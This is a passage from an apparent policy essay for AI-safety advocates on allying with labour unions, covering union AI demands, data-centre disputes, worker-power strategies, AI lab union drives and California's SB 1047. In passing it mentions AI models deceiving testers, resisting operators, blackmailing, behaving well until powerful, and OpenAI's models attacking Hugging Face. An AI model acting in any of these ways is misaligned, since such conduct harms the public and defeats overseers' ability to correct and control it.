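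4. Unions should help to run retraining.
5. Workers should take part in AI research that taxpayers fund.
6. Workers should be able to override AI decisions, and companies should pay when AI does harm.
7. Governments should not buy unsafe AI.
8. The law should protect civil rights and elections from biased algorithms and deepfakes.

Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, presented a survey of more than 1,200 workers in April 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026) reports that 95 per cent wanted a human to make decisions on hiring, firing and pay, and 94 per cent thought employers should tell workers if AI was monitoring them. Only 7 per cent said their employer had done so, and the AFL-CIO's *New Polling* reports that 70 per cent said their employer had not.

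This doesn't mean that 70 per cent of workers are secretly monitored, because only about half said their employer used AI at all, and an employer that doesn't monitor anyone with AI has nothing to disclose. The federation was also testing support for its own programme, and few people will tell a pollster that a machine should decide who gets fired. The sample size is a little unclear too. Digital Watch's *Workers demand human oversight as AI reshapes workplaces in USA* gives 1,588 respondents, perhaps because that figure includes people who were not working.

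Democrats and Republicans differed by only 3 to 6 points on transparency, human oversight and workers' say in how employers use AI. A legislator from either party could support these demands without upsetting many of her voters.

British and European federations have similar demands but rely more on legislation. The TUC published a draft bill in April 2024 that would give workers a right to human review of high-risk decisions and require employers to consult unions about the systems that make them. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) has called for an EU directive on algorithms at work. The AFL-CIO puts bargaining first, although few American workers are in unions. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026) puts membership at only 5.9 per cent of private-sector workers outside construction in 2025. Contract clauses would protect almost none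 of the others, which is one reason the federation also wants state laws. Neither the TUC's bill nor the AFL-CIO's principles would limit how powerful a model a company may train.

### Demands that also reduce the danger

The AFL-CIO wants employers to test AI systems for dangers to workers and the public. This could mean checking that a scheduling program does not give older staff the worst shifts, but such a test would not show whether a more powerful model would resist its operators. The demand helps reduce the risk of losing control of AI only if someone independent also tests the underlying model before release. But a union that already opposes using untested AI has accepted the principle of testing, so an advocate only has to argue about which tests are needed.

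**Human authority over decisions.** Suppose a hospital uses software to decide which patients need a nurse at night. If nurses can overrule it, the hospital has to keep enough nurses who can judge a patient's condition without it. Otherwise that skill may fade, and after some years switching the software off would put patients at risk. If the same thing happened in banks, power grids and armies, people could become unable to do without AI even if it had always worked as instructed. A right to overrule AI slows this down, but it doesn't protect against a system that escapes from a laboratory before it is deployed.

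Two large unions have applied the same principle beyond ordinary management. AFSCME, which represents state and local government workers, opposes letting AI decide people's rights, for example whether they qualify for a public service. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) opposes unrestricted use of AI in war. In its July 2026 resolution, *Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the AFT also promises to fight for workers' right to refuse unsafe or untested AI that their employer adopted without consulting them.

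The AFL-CIO wants financial penalties large enough to make companies develop safer systems. If developers are liable as well as employers, they have a reason to test a model before selling it. This demand fits well with Hawley and Murphy's bill on hacking by AI agents, though, like the bill, it offers only weak protection against extinction.

**Whistleblower protection** may be the closest match, because people who work at AI companies are workers too. One law could cover a nurse who reports a bad diagnosis and an engineer who reports that a model tried to deceive its testers. The wording matters because the AFL-CIO's principle covers people who report "harms and misuses", but the engineer may want to report a danger before it has harmed anyone.

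The AFL-CIO's *Resolution 7* (2026) also calls more broadly for a future in which working people decide "how and whether" companies develop advanced technologies. Taken literally, "whether" would include a power to stop superintelligence. The delegates were probably thinking of warehouse robots, but an advocate can fairly ask a union whether it would apply the word to superintelligence too.

### Demands that make little difference

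Copyright payments would make training data more expensive, but the richest companies could afford it, and a model trained on licensed novels would be just as hard to control. Telling workers that software is monitoring them protects their privacy but does not change the software. Retraining workers does not make AI less dangerous either, and neither does the 32-hour week that Shawn Fain, president of the United Auto Workers, has been pressing for.

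An advocate can support any of these without harming her own cause. Supporting them still takes time, and MIRI would object that each one gives somebody a reason to leave the coalition. It is probably best to endorse them when a union asks, in return for its attention to a clause on testing.

### Demands that pull the other way

Training the most advanced AI takes enormous computing power, which companies get by building data centres. In its resolution, the AFL-CIO demands that companies build them in the United States with union labour. It also wants more electricity from every source and faster permits for energy projects. Conditions on water use and taxes might slow construction somewhat, but a union whose members depend on the next data centre for work has a reason to oppose anything that could cancel it, including limits on AI training.

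A tax on AI companies could create a similar problem later. The AFT wants a "tech tax" that would help fund schools, health care and pension protections. That seems fair if AI takes people's jobs, but a teacher whose pension depends on the tax would lose money if the government made companies stop. Norway, for example, has an oil fund and still drills for oil. Advocates don't have to oppose the tax, but they should be wary of a deal that substitutes it for limits on dangerous systems.

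### Why the data-centre fight splits the unions

In March 2026, Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to pause data-centre construction until Congress had passed federal safeguards. When Sanders appeared with union leaders in April, their complaints were about jobs. Shapero reports that Fain compared promises about AI with those politicians made about NAFTA, the trade deal that many people blame for the loss of American factory jobs. The union leaders' appearance with Sanders did not mean that organised labour supported the pause.

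According to Bloomberg Law, about half a dozen leaders of AFL-CIO unions stood with Sanders, but only those from National Nurses United and the Association of Flight Attendants explicitly supported a slowdown. Randi Weingarten, the AFT's president, later said of her appearance that "we did not call for the moratorium". She was leaving the question to the AFL-CIO.

Delegates settled the question at the federation's convention in Minneapolis in June by adopting the resolution that asked for union labour and for companies to pay their share of energy and water costs, but not for a pause. Chrissy Lynch, who leads the Massachusetts AFL-CIO, said in Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) that hospitals and universities need data centres too. After the convention, Shuler answered "No" when Semafor asked about a moratorium.

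The members' positions remained far apart:

| Union or federation | Position on data centres, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Building trades federation (NABTU) | Wants more of them, for the jobs |
| Electrical workers (IBEW) | Told members in May to lobby Congress against bans |
| AFL-CIO | Build with union labour, no moratorium |
| AFT | No moratorium, defers to the AFL-CIO |
| AFSCME | Affiliates should consider supporting state and local moratoriums |
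| Flight attendants | Support a slowdown |
| National Nurses United | Backs Sanders's bill |
| University professors (AAUP) | Backs Sanders's bill, though it is affiliated with the AFT |

The flight attendants' position on the bill is unclear. Bloomberg Law reported in June that they had not formally endorsed it, but *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) listed them among the bill's backers in August.

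Data centres account for only 2.3 per cent of American construction spending, so the building trades could survive without them, but a particular union branch may depend on them much more. A branch of the Boilermakers in south-western Pennsylvania, where power plants had been closing, took no apprentices for four years and is now assembling a class of more than 200, according to Fortune (2026). Asking that branch to support a pause means asking it to turn the apprentices away. Technology companies also spend tens of millions of dollars on training for the skilled trades, some of it through unions.

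The AFL-CIO has survived similar disputes, for instance over coal and climate change. Todd Vachon, who studies labour at Rutgers University, thinks this one is more direct because "the actual technology is the threat". Electricians who work on data centres may be helping to build the technology that replaces members of other unions.

Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) nonetheless argues that the building trades could work with opponents of data centres, because public anger puts construction unions in a good position to make demands of AI companies, including on safety. Opposition to local data centres rose from 49 per cent in March to 61 per cent in July, so companies badly need supporters at council meetings, and construction unions often provide them. A union could refuse to speak for a project until the company accepted independent safety tests.

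Construction unions have some leverage, but it is limited. About 11 per cent of construction workers belong to a union, so a company could look for non-union contractors. A union would also be risking its own members' work for a demand that mostly benefits other people. It would be more likely to use its influence to get apprenticeships, and I can't see how an advocate could blame it for that.

### A teachers' union that takes the companies' money

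The AFT criticises AI companies and is also taking $23 million from three of them. The money pays for the National Academy for AI Instruction. The union announced the academy in July 2025 and aims to train 400,000 teachers over five years. Microsoft is giving $12.5 million, OpenAI $10 million (a fifth of it in technical resources) and Anthropic $500,000, according to Castanet's *Big Tech is paying millions to train teachers on AI*. Educators design and lead the courses, which use several companies' tools, and the union owns the material. Weingarten says that nobody else was offering to help and that the union approached the companies first.

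Critics find this funding hard to accept. In *An Uncomfortable Union*, firstfish compares it to a tobacco company paying for courses on nicotine addiction. Futurism mentioned the funding when it reported on Weingarten's speech beside Sanders.

The companies' funding, about $2.50 per union member a year, did not stop Weingarten from calling in May 2026 for a ban on AI tools for elementary school pupils and on companion chatbots for children under 16. She said the companies had kept their promise not to influence the courses, but had been slow to accept the union's standards on safety and privacy because they would have to change their products (Sparks, 2026, *Teachers’ Union’s AI Plan Seeks ‘Big Tech Tax,’ Elementary Screen Bans*).

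Microsoft agreed in September to a version of those standards that AFT (2026) described as legally enforceable. Anthropic followed in November with an agreement that AFT (2026) said would cover thousands of schools. The World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026) argues that the Microsoft deal is much weaker than it sounds. The deal stops Microsoft from training AI on student and teacher data, but according to this account it excludes general products such as Copilot and Teams, applies to a school district only on request, and expires after two years. If the exclusions are that broad, the deal leaves out the software that many schools use most. The site is hostile to union leaders, so an advocate should read the agreement herself before repeating these claims.

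In its July resolution, the AFT called for AI research free of industry funding but also promised to promote the academy that the industry funds. Having built a training programme on company money, the union may find it awkward to tell teachers to stop using the companies' products altogether, so an advocate should expect it to support rules for AI more readily than a halt. An advocate whose own salary comes from an early investor in Anthropic is also badly placed to criticise the union's funding.

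### Members who disagree with their leaders

The IBEW's leaders argue that union labour is "essential to the future of AI", but some of the electricians who build data centres regard the work as selling out, according to *Some Electricians Think Building Data Centers Is for Sellouts*. An essay published by the AAUP urged academic workers at the University of Michigan to join local residents in stopping a data centre linked to the university. It was about war and the university's finances as much as working conditions.

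Members sometimes change a union's policy. AFSCME's *Data Centers* (2026), the resolution that tells affiliates to consider supporting moratoriums, came from delegates in Pennsylvania and Oregon rather than from the national board. The convention approved it in August, two months after the AFL-CIO, the federation AFSCME belongs to, decided against a moratorium. Member unions can therefore take a different position from the federation's.

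*The Varied Voice of Labor* (2025), which draws on a survey of 3,000 workers, warns against treating union members as one bloc, because their views vary by union, industry and background. An advocate who finds a sympathetic electrician can't assume that other electricians agree with him. If she quotes him in public against his own union, she will probably lose any chance of working with its leaders.

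### What advocates and unions have done together

The clearest example is the joint letter to Congress that the AFL-CIO signed with Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation. The Economic Policy Institute organised the letter in spring 2026 with the AFL-CIO's technology institute and two other groups, and reproduces it in *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). The AFT, AFSCME and the service employees' union also signed, and FLI added its name after the letter had gone to Congress.

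The letter asks for worker protections and for a federal law that leaves states free to go further. It does not mention superintelligence, extinction or loss of control. So it shows that safety advocates will sign a union's text, which is easier than getting a union to sign a text written by safety advocates. No national building trades union signed the letter.

In September, Shuler and Weingarten both took part in the Pro-Human Assembly, the conference that Sanders and Steve Bannon attended. Weingarten then wrote a column, AFT's *AI safety must be the priority* (2026), urging officials to make safety as important as innovation. Unions have also signed a declaration that FLI promoted. These contacts are encouraging, but we can't tell from a list of names who initiated them, how many unions refused or what anyone conceded. ControlAI can at least report how many of the legislators it briefed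 went on to sign. The advice below is based on how unions make decisions, and its success rate hasn't been measured.

### How to approach a union

An advocate should first find out who has the authority to agree to a request. Shuler can speak for the AFL-CIO, but only within what its convention decided. The June convention set the agenda for the next five years, according to North Shore AFL-CIO's *A Summary of Resolutions Passed at the 30th AFL-CIO Convention*, so an advocate should look for support in the existing resolutions instead of hoping for new ones. Each member union has its own convention, board and president. An advocate who wants a contract clause needs the people who negotiate that contract, and they may have no interest in federal policy.

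A state federation is probably the best place to start for help with a law. Shuler told Semafor that the AFL-CIO is concentrating on the states because little is happening in Washington. It works through central labour councils, which bring together the unions in an area and can send members to talk to their legislators. It also has a task force on state AI policy, led by Lynch and by Lorena Gonzalez of the California federation. A union member who shares the advocate's concern can make the introduction, and will be received more warmly than a stranger from a think tank.

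She should also speak to the building trades early, even if she expects them to refuse. If they first hear about a bill when it reaches committee, they may assume it threatens their work and oppose all of it. She can explain that the bill would regulate which systems a company may train and would not ban new data centres, though companies might build fewer.

Then she should offer something before asking for anything. Unions know far more about workplaces than she does, but probably few of them have staff who know how to test an AI model. She could check whether a proposed clause on "testing" would force a company to test anything, find an engineer to give evidence for a union's bill, or explain to a bargaining committee what a piece of software can do. She could also sign the union's own letter, which takes little effort and shows that she has read it.

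The request should use as much of the union's existing policy as possible. For example:

> Before a company sells a general-purpose AI system for use at work, an independent body should test whether people can correct it and shut it down. The company should publish the results. Workers should be able to refuse a system that failed, and no employer or AI company may punish anyone who reports a danger.

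The AFL-CIO already supports testing, transparency and whistleblower protection, and the AFT supports a right to refuse untested systems. The proposal adds an independent body and a test for control. A union officer can take the proposal to her board without asking it to decide whether AI will kill everyone.

Some requests are likely to end the conversation. The AFL-CIO has just refused to back a data-centre moratorium, so asking for one would show that the advocate hadn't checked its position. Asking a construction union to endorse a halt to AI would be nearly as unwise. She shouldn't ask a union to drop one of its own demands in favour of hers. She also shouldn't treat a leader's appearance at a press conference as an endorsement, as the confusion over Sanders's moratorium shows. If she is meeting the union because she is worried about extinction, she has to say so, as she would to anyone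 else.

### "You are distracting people and advertising for the companies"

A union officer may well object that superintelligence distracts from the harms AI is doing now, and this objection is partly about time. Shuler calls AI "a right now issue". A union lobbyist who spends an afternoon on superintelligence can't spend it on the software that warehouses use to discipline members today. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments don't answer this objection, because they measured what readers worried about, not how lobbyists spend their time.

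The complaint is fair when an advocate turns up only to discuss superintelligence, so the best reply is to help with the warehouse software. FLI's signature on a letter that never mentions extinction is more useful here than a study.

The charge that warnings about AI are advertising is harder to answer. The AFL-CIO's resolution accuses technology billionaires of promoting "false, utopian visions" based on technologies that are often "fundamentally flawed". To someone who believes this, a warning that AI could overpower humanity sounds like another boast about the product. Such a warning might even encourage employers to replace workers sooner.

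A warning about AI can help to sell it and still be true, so it makes sense to look at what the speaker wants done about the risk. A company that warns of extinction and then lobbies against state laws deserves suspicion. Independent tests, liability and a government power to stop a release would all cost AI companies money, so someone who calls for these measures is unlikely to be advertising the companies' products.

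The advocate can make the charge less plausible by not relying on company executives as witnesses, which ControlAI's briefings partly do. Unions have better material of their own. AFSCME's *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (2026), a resolution about public employees' jobs, says that AI systems invent statistics, discriminate, and "cheat, manipulate and blackmail". The last complaint is close to what safety researchers worry about. A system can be both unreliable and dangerous, so the officer can want someone to test for this behaviour without believing the companies' promises. But the argument about extinction would make sense to her only if she accepted that AI could become much more capable.

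Some union leaders already use stronger language. When the AFL-CIO launched its programme, Gonzalez called unregulated AI "an existential threat to workers, the public and humanity". She may have meant extinction, or the end of decent jobs and a functioning democracy. Advocates should ask her what she meant before putting the quotation on a leaflet.

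## Using workers' own power to slow AI development

Legislators can ignore a letter to Congress even if a union signs it. Two other proposals rely on what workers can do themselves. In one, people who lose their jobs to AI become angry enough to force governments to ban AI research. In the other, the people who build AI refuse to do some of the work.

### From lost jobs to a ban

The first proposal comes from Sterri and Skjelbred's *Automation and its Discontents* (2025), published in the journal Philosophy of AI. They start from the view that humanity may need a long-lasting ban on advanced AI research to survive, and argue that unemployment could create enough political pressure for one. If AI rapidly replaces workers in many countries at once, they expect unions to turn against it and make governments sign and enforce a global ban. The workers would be acting to defend their jobs, and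 protection from extinction would be a side effect.

For this to happen, jobs have to disappear quickly and visibly, and workers have to blame AI for it. Unions in different countries then have to act together and demand a ban instead of money. Sterri and Skjelbred admit that gradual automation would defeat the plan. Workers would have time to find other jobs, governments could calm them with small concessions, and people who lost work might blame themselves for not learning new skills.

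So far, the job losses look gradual. Sterri and Skjelbred cite work by the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen as evidence that displacement has begun. In August 2026, the same economists published an update whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, though it found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. But graduates who can't find work are hard to organise, because they have no workplace, no union and no employer to strike against.

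In their focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues also found some of the self-blame that Sterri and Skjelbred worry about. Warner and Hawley's bill on quarterly layoff reports could matter more to this strategy than it seems, because workers can't blame AI for job losses that nobody has counted.

Unions have sometimes cooperated across borders. In 1997, dockworkers in several countries stopped work in support of sacked dockers in Liverpool, but the Liverpool dockers did not get their jobs back. Britain and the United States restrict strikes in support of another employer's workers. China is a bigger problem, because its only legal union federation answers to the Communist Party. If unions won a ban everywhere except China, other governments would hear the same complaint about falling behind that Congress hears now.

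The last step, from workers' anger to a ban, has the least historical support. When English textile workers smashed machines in the 1810s, the government sent in soldiers and hanged some of the workers, and the machines stayed. Later unions mostly bargained over the terms on which machines were introduced. In 1960, the dockworkers' union on the American West Coast let employers mechanise in return for guaranteed wages and money for early retirement. Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts took a harder line. They struck for three days in October 2024, and their new contract kept a ban on full automation. But the ban covers only their own ports and does not stop anyone from developing better cranes.

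Neither the AFL-CIO nor the teachers' union has so far asked for a halt to AI research. This is rational, because a ban on more powerful models would mainly help people who still have jobs. It would not restore jobs already lost to existing models, so a laid-off accountant gains more from unemployment benefits.

Unions could instead demand a ban on using AI at work, which would help both groups. Sterri and Skjelbred think this would be dangerous, because investors could keep paying for research while they waited for the ban to end. The most capable systems would then reach the public all at once.

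### What the plan asks of advocates

Since the plan needs rapid job losses, Sterri and Skjelbred suggest that advocates might have to support faster automation in the short run and oppose measures that soften it, such as labour protections, taxes on AI deployment and a universal basic income. They write that workers "need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion".

Sterri and Skjelbred recognise that no union would trust people who had lobbied against its members' protections. They propose that some AI safety advocates speed up automation while others befriend the unions, but they do not say whether the arrangement could stay secret. It probably could not, because they have published it in a journal. Advocates following this plan also could not tell the union officer, the legislator and the pastor the same thing.

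They also acknowledge that mass unemployment could leave more skilled people willing to misuse AI, bring authoritarian governments to power and raise the risk of war. They call their strategy "ethically dubious", but defend it by arguing that society normally lets firms replace workers with machines because almost everyone gains in the long run.

That defence works well for an employer who automates a factory to make cheaper shoes, but poorly for someone who wants the layoffs to hurt because suffering is politically useful, and who hopes to halt the technology before most of the gains arrive.

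A milder version of the plan avoids these problems. Advocates can support the protections unions want and prepare a proposal on frontier research in case unemployment rises sharply anyway. They give up the part of the plan meant to cause the backlash, but they keep their allies.

### Waiting for an accident

Sterri and Skjelbred offer their plan as an alternative to one from the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, who argue that preventing small AI accidents could make extinction more likely. People rarely ban something that hasn't visibly hurt anyone, so safety work that prevents accidents may also keep the public complacent. On this view, it might be better to let accidents happen and use one to win a ban.

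Sterri and Skjelbred object on ethical grounds that this makes serious harm more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come and may prove unnecessary. They say the three philosophers give no argument that this is permissible, and they consider it closer to terrorism than their own plan is.

They also doubt that it would work. A company can describe a small accident as a glitch that it has fixed, and after a very large one it may be too late to act. There may also be no useful accident, because a system that intends to deceive people has good reason to behave well until it is powerful enough to stop pretending.

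The ethical objection applies to people who let accidents happen, not to those who try to prevent one, fail, and then ask legislators to learn from it, as advocates did after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

That accident is the nearest thing to a test of the two strategies. It drew legislators' attention to the AI systems and led to bills on "kill switches" and liability. It probably also increased British support for a ban on superintelligence. Worry about job losses drew attention to workers' incomes instead, and produced proposals for layoff statistics and a training fund. This is only one accident, and none of these bills had become law by early December, but it counts against the claim that unemployment is the more promising route to a ban.

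It also strengthens an objection that Sterri and Skjelbred raise against their own argument, that AI could become dangerous long before it has replaced enough workers to cause a revolt. They answer that investors will stop paying unless companies keep selling useful products, so widespread automation should come before the danger. But investors can fund a company for years on the promise of future profits. And if the first job that AI automates thoroughly is AI research, AI could improve very quickly while most accountants still have their jobs.

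### What AI researchers could refuse to do

Companies find it hard to replace the people who train the most advanced models, because few others know how. *Unions for AI safety?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a union of these workers could demand a slower pace from several companies at once. A company that slows down alone fears being overtaken, but a strike at all the companies would slow its rivals too.

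A union might also avoid the antitrust problem that AI executives complain about. American antitrust law largely exempts unions that pursue their members' interests, although a union that served as a front for the companies would lose the exemption. Hawley, who refuses to let large firms coordinate, might find it harder to object to their employees coordinating.

A "research strike" is the form of protest that would suit researchers best. According to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*, this means refusing work that would significantly improve core products such as Google's Gemini. The existing product would keep running, so customers might notice nothing, but after two months Google would have fallen behind its competitors. This seriously threatens Google but does much less to slow AI as a whole, because a strike at one company mostly changes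 which company is ahead.

The evidence on how much power these workers have is mixed. In 2018, Google gave up Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, after thousands of employees signed a petition against it and several resigned. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, reports that current and former employees think layoffs and cost-cutting in the industry have since weakened workers' power. In 2024, Google fired 28 people who had protested against its cloud contract with Israel. A worker at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, told The National that management had ignored two petitions with hundreds of signatures each (*Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military*, 2026).

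Steinhorn (2026) is more optimistic in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*. She reports that DeepMind has had no layoffs in years and that the company worries a great deal about people leaving. Both accounts can be true, since researchers are much harder to replace than most technology workers.

Their advantage may not last. DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that they want a union before companies can claim that AI does research as well as employees do. If the companies automate AI research, the threat of a research strike will be weakest when advocates would most want to use it.

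### Would they want to slow down?

Commenters on *Unions for AI safety?* doubted that researchers are more cautious than their managers. They said many researchers enjoy working on the newest systems, own shares in their company, or left Google because they found it too slow. The essay's author replied that unions have a long tradition of promoting safety, and knew of no union that had tried to speed up a technology. The electrical workers' union has come close by telling its members to lobby against bans on data centres.

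Steinhorn cites official figures showing that 3.7 per cent of American computer and mathematical workers belong to a union, compared with 10 per cent in other occupations, and attributes the weakness of unions in technology partly to good salaries and stock options. A researcher who owns shares in her employer would put her own savings at risk by striking.

She can also leave, since other employers want her skills. Leaving is easier for an individual, but every critic who resigns takes a vote away from the union. One commenter on the essay warns that if managers start to associate safety concerns with slowing the company down, they may stop hiring people who voice them.

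The law also limits what unions can force employers to discuss. If a British employer won't recognise a union, the union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body, to compel recognition. According to the government's *Statutory recognition guidance on Part I of Schedule A1*, this gives the union a right to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. Unite's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* lists the same three subjects. Google could therefore lose a vote, recognise the union and still refuse to discuss which models it trains or who buys them. American law is somewhat broader because it includes working conditions, but it lets management make most decisions about what to produce.

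A company can agree to discuss more than the law requires. So the researchers' real protection on these subjects would be that they are hard to replace, and the union would mainly help them act together.

### The union drive at Google DeepMind

The most advanced attempt, at DeepMind's London office, began as a protest against military work. In February 2025, Google removed a public promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. In April 2026, it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". More than 600 employees signed a letter opposing the deal.

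In May, members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind voted by 98 per cent to seek recognition jointly with the union Unite. Only people who had already joined the union took part, so the result does not measure support among all of the roughly 1,000 staff the bid covers. The workers want Google to restore its promise and stop the Israeli and American militaries using its AI. They also want an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds.

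Google turned down voluntary recognition two weeks later but agreed to talks through Acas, the state-backed conciliation service. According to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026), the two sides then had 20 working days for talks, which they could extend, before the unions could go to the Central Arbitration Committee. The committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) lists an earlier application concerning Google UK, which evidently did not win recognition, since Google said in May 2026 that it had no recognised union in Britain.

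The talks had not produced a union by 1 December, but Steinhorn reported that the office, which she puts at 1,200 people, would vote soon. More people have to vote yes than no, and the organisers hope that over half the office will take part. According to Steinhorn, management first claimed that unions were undemocratic and now argues that employees may bargain over issues like hours and holiday pay but not over which projects they work on.

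A vote at another company should worry the organisers a little. Staff at Rockstar Games' British offices rejected union recognition by 75.3 per cent to 24.7 in late November, on a turnout of 93.2 per cent, according to Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026). The two cases differ a lot, because Rockstar had fired 31 union members the year before and released its biggest game during the ballot. But the result shows how much the views of committed members can differ from those of their colleagues.

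The campaign achieved its clearest success without union recognition. In October, Sofia Liguori, a research engineer and union organiser, resigned and told the BBC that her contract forbade her to criticise Google for life. Andreas Kirsch, another researcher who had resigned, published the clause's wording. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that a Google executive then told staff the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave, and that Google dropped the lifelong restriction for new employees. Existing contracts had not changed, although Steinhorn says the company is looking at amending them.

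British law already overrides such a clause when someone reports a danger to health and safety, but few people want to risk a court case over whether their warning qualifies. Removing the clause could help prevent loss of control, because a researcher who has seen a model resist its operators could talk about it after leaving.

Liguori did not resign over loss of control, however. In an interview described by HR NEWS in *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*, she said the danger was a "specific human choice" to deploy AI without limits, and that attention to "rogue" models lets company leaders avoid responsibility. She also thought staff should have gone on strike this year. An advocate would misrepresent this campaign by calling it an effort to slow AI, but could still support the ethics body and the right to refuse work, since both could apply to a model that had failed a safety test.

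### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, a much larger group of AI workers publicly asked the US for a way to pace AI. Their statement, which Encode helped to organise, had 1,134 signatories at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and soon had more than 1,200. The signatories worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies.

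*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warns that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

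The employees who signed the letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet, though some headlines suggested they had. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this is why so many people signed. The letter asks for preparation, avoids the word "pause" and doesn't spell out the threat of extinction, so people could support it without agreeing on how bad things are. Their views clearly differed. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes an OpenAI researcher who hopes the new controls won't become excessive, and describes a Google employee who thinks pacing could do more harm than good but would rather plan than panic.

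The signatories included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Their names made the letter more newsworthy, but their involvement also sets it apart from a union, which bargains with the people in charge. They could sign alongside their staff because the letter asked the government to act and required nothing of their companies. None of the signatories promised to stop work if the government didn't act.

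An open letter can gather people from rival companies, which no union of AI researchers has done, and it needs no ballot or legal process. But an employer can ignore it. According to Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde*, nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter in March against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Google made its deal with the Pentagon the following month. A union without bargaining rights also has to rely on petitions. The Alphabet Workers Union, which has no contract covering Google's workforce, collected more than 500 signatures in November to ask that schools be able to turn off AI in Google's search engine.

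The July letter quickly drew friendly statements from OpenAI and Anthropic. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI agreed with the idea of potentially pacing development and hoped to contribute to government-led work. Anthropic said it was "glad to see broad agreement". Neither company accepted a new obligation. Sam Altman said the same day that companies might have to pace development, but he was talking about the Hugging Face attack and might well have said it without the letter. The signatories had addressed their request to the government, which was less encouraging, as Trump's speech at the United Nations in September showed.

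Some AI company employees went further in September and endorsed Sanders and Casar's ban, though that still leaves the decision to Congress. OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, who signed the July letter, wrote that he would like companies to start designing ways to slow down before the government gets involved. The letter's signatories could demand this from their own employers.

They could also say what they will refuse to do. For example, researchers at several companies could pledge not to let a model conduct AI research until independent testers had checked whether people could still correct it and shut it down. Far fewer than 1,100 people would sign, and probably few executives would. But if most of the people who knew how to run that research signed, the companies would have to take the pledge seriously.

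## Passing state laws with unions and civil society groups

Unlike a pledge among researchers, a state law binds every developer it covers, whether or not the developer agrees to it. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on catastrophic risks from AI since 2025. California's record is the most useful for judging what a coalition adds, because legislative staff publish analyses that list the organisations for and against each bill. There, a bill's "sponsors" are the outside groups that propose and promote it, and its "author" is the legislator who introduces it.

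### SB 1047 and the unions that came late

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in early 2024. Its sponsors were Encode, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Economic Security California Action, a group that campaigns against corporate concentration. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill from that April (2024) lists 41 supporters, mostly AI safety groups and small technology firms. Its summary mentions support from "labor organizations", but the list contains only one union, the Iron Workers.

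At that stage, a developer would have had to certify, before training a very large model, that it would not have hazardous capabilities such as helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction. A developer that couldn't certify this would have had to follow a written safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and refrain from training it if an unreasonable risk remained. A new state office would have overseen these requirements.

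Economic Security California Action got clauses in the bill that suited its own aims. The bill would have required cloud companies and AI developers to publish their prices and treat customers alike, and the state to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. Neither clause did much about the risk of losing control of AI, but they gave a group that worries about monopolies a reason to help. Even the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group that opposed the bill, praised CalCompute.

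Some of the opponents' complaints were reasonable. The California Chamber of Commerce pointed out that a developer has to train a model before anyone can test it, so the bill required an answer before the evidence existed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) removed that requirement in June. It also clarified that developers need only be able to shut down copies they control, which addressed a fear among programmers who share models freely. But it also strengthened the bill by requiring independent audits from 2028.

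In August, Wiener accepted several amendments from Anthropic. They clarified that the state would not punish a company unless its model harmed the public (Fortune, 2024). This is a large concession in a law about catastrophes, because it gives a careless company less to fear before anything goes wrong. Anthropic then said that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh the costs" (Fortune, 2024), but never formally endorsed it. The amendments did not satisfy the trade groups either. The California Chamber of Commerce wrote in its *Floor Alert* (2024) that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix the bill.

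SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, stayed out of the debate while SB 1047 was in the legislature, according to Variety. It wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on 9 September, after the bill had passed and its text could no longer be changed. Its lobbyist started from something members had experienced, fake pornographic images made with AI, and called the bill "a measured first step". The other Hollywood unions did not get involved.

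By the end of the month, the sponsors also had the support of the California Federation of Labor Unions, the service employees' union (SEIU) and the food and commercial workers' union (UFCW). More than 4,000 people had phoned the governor's office, according to *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action.

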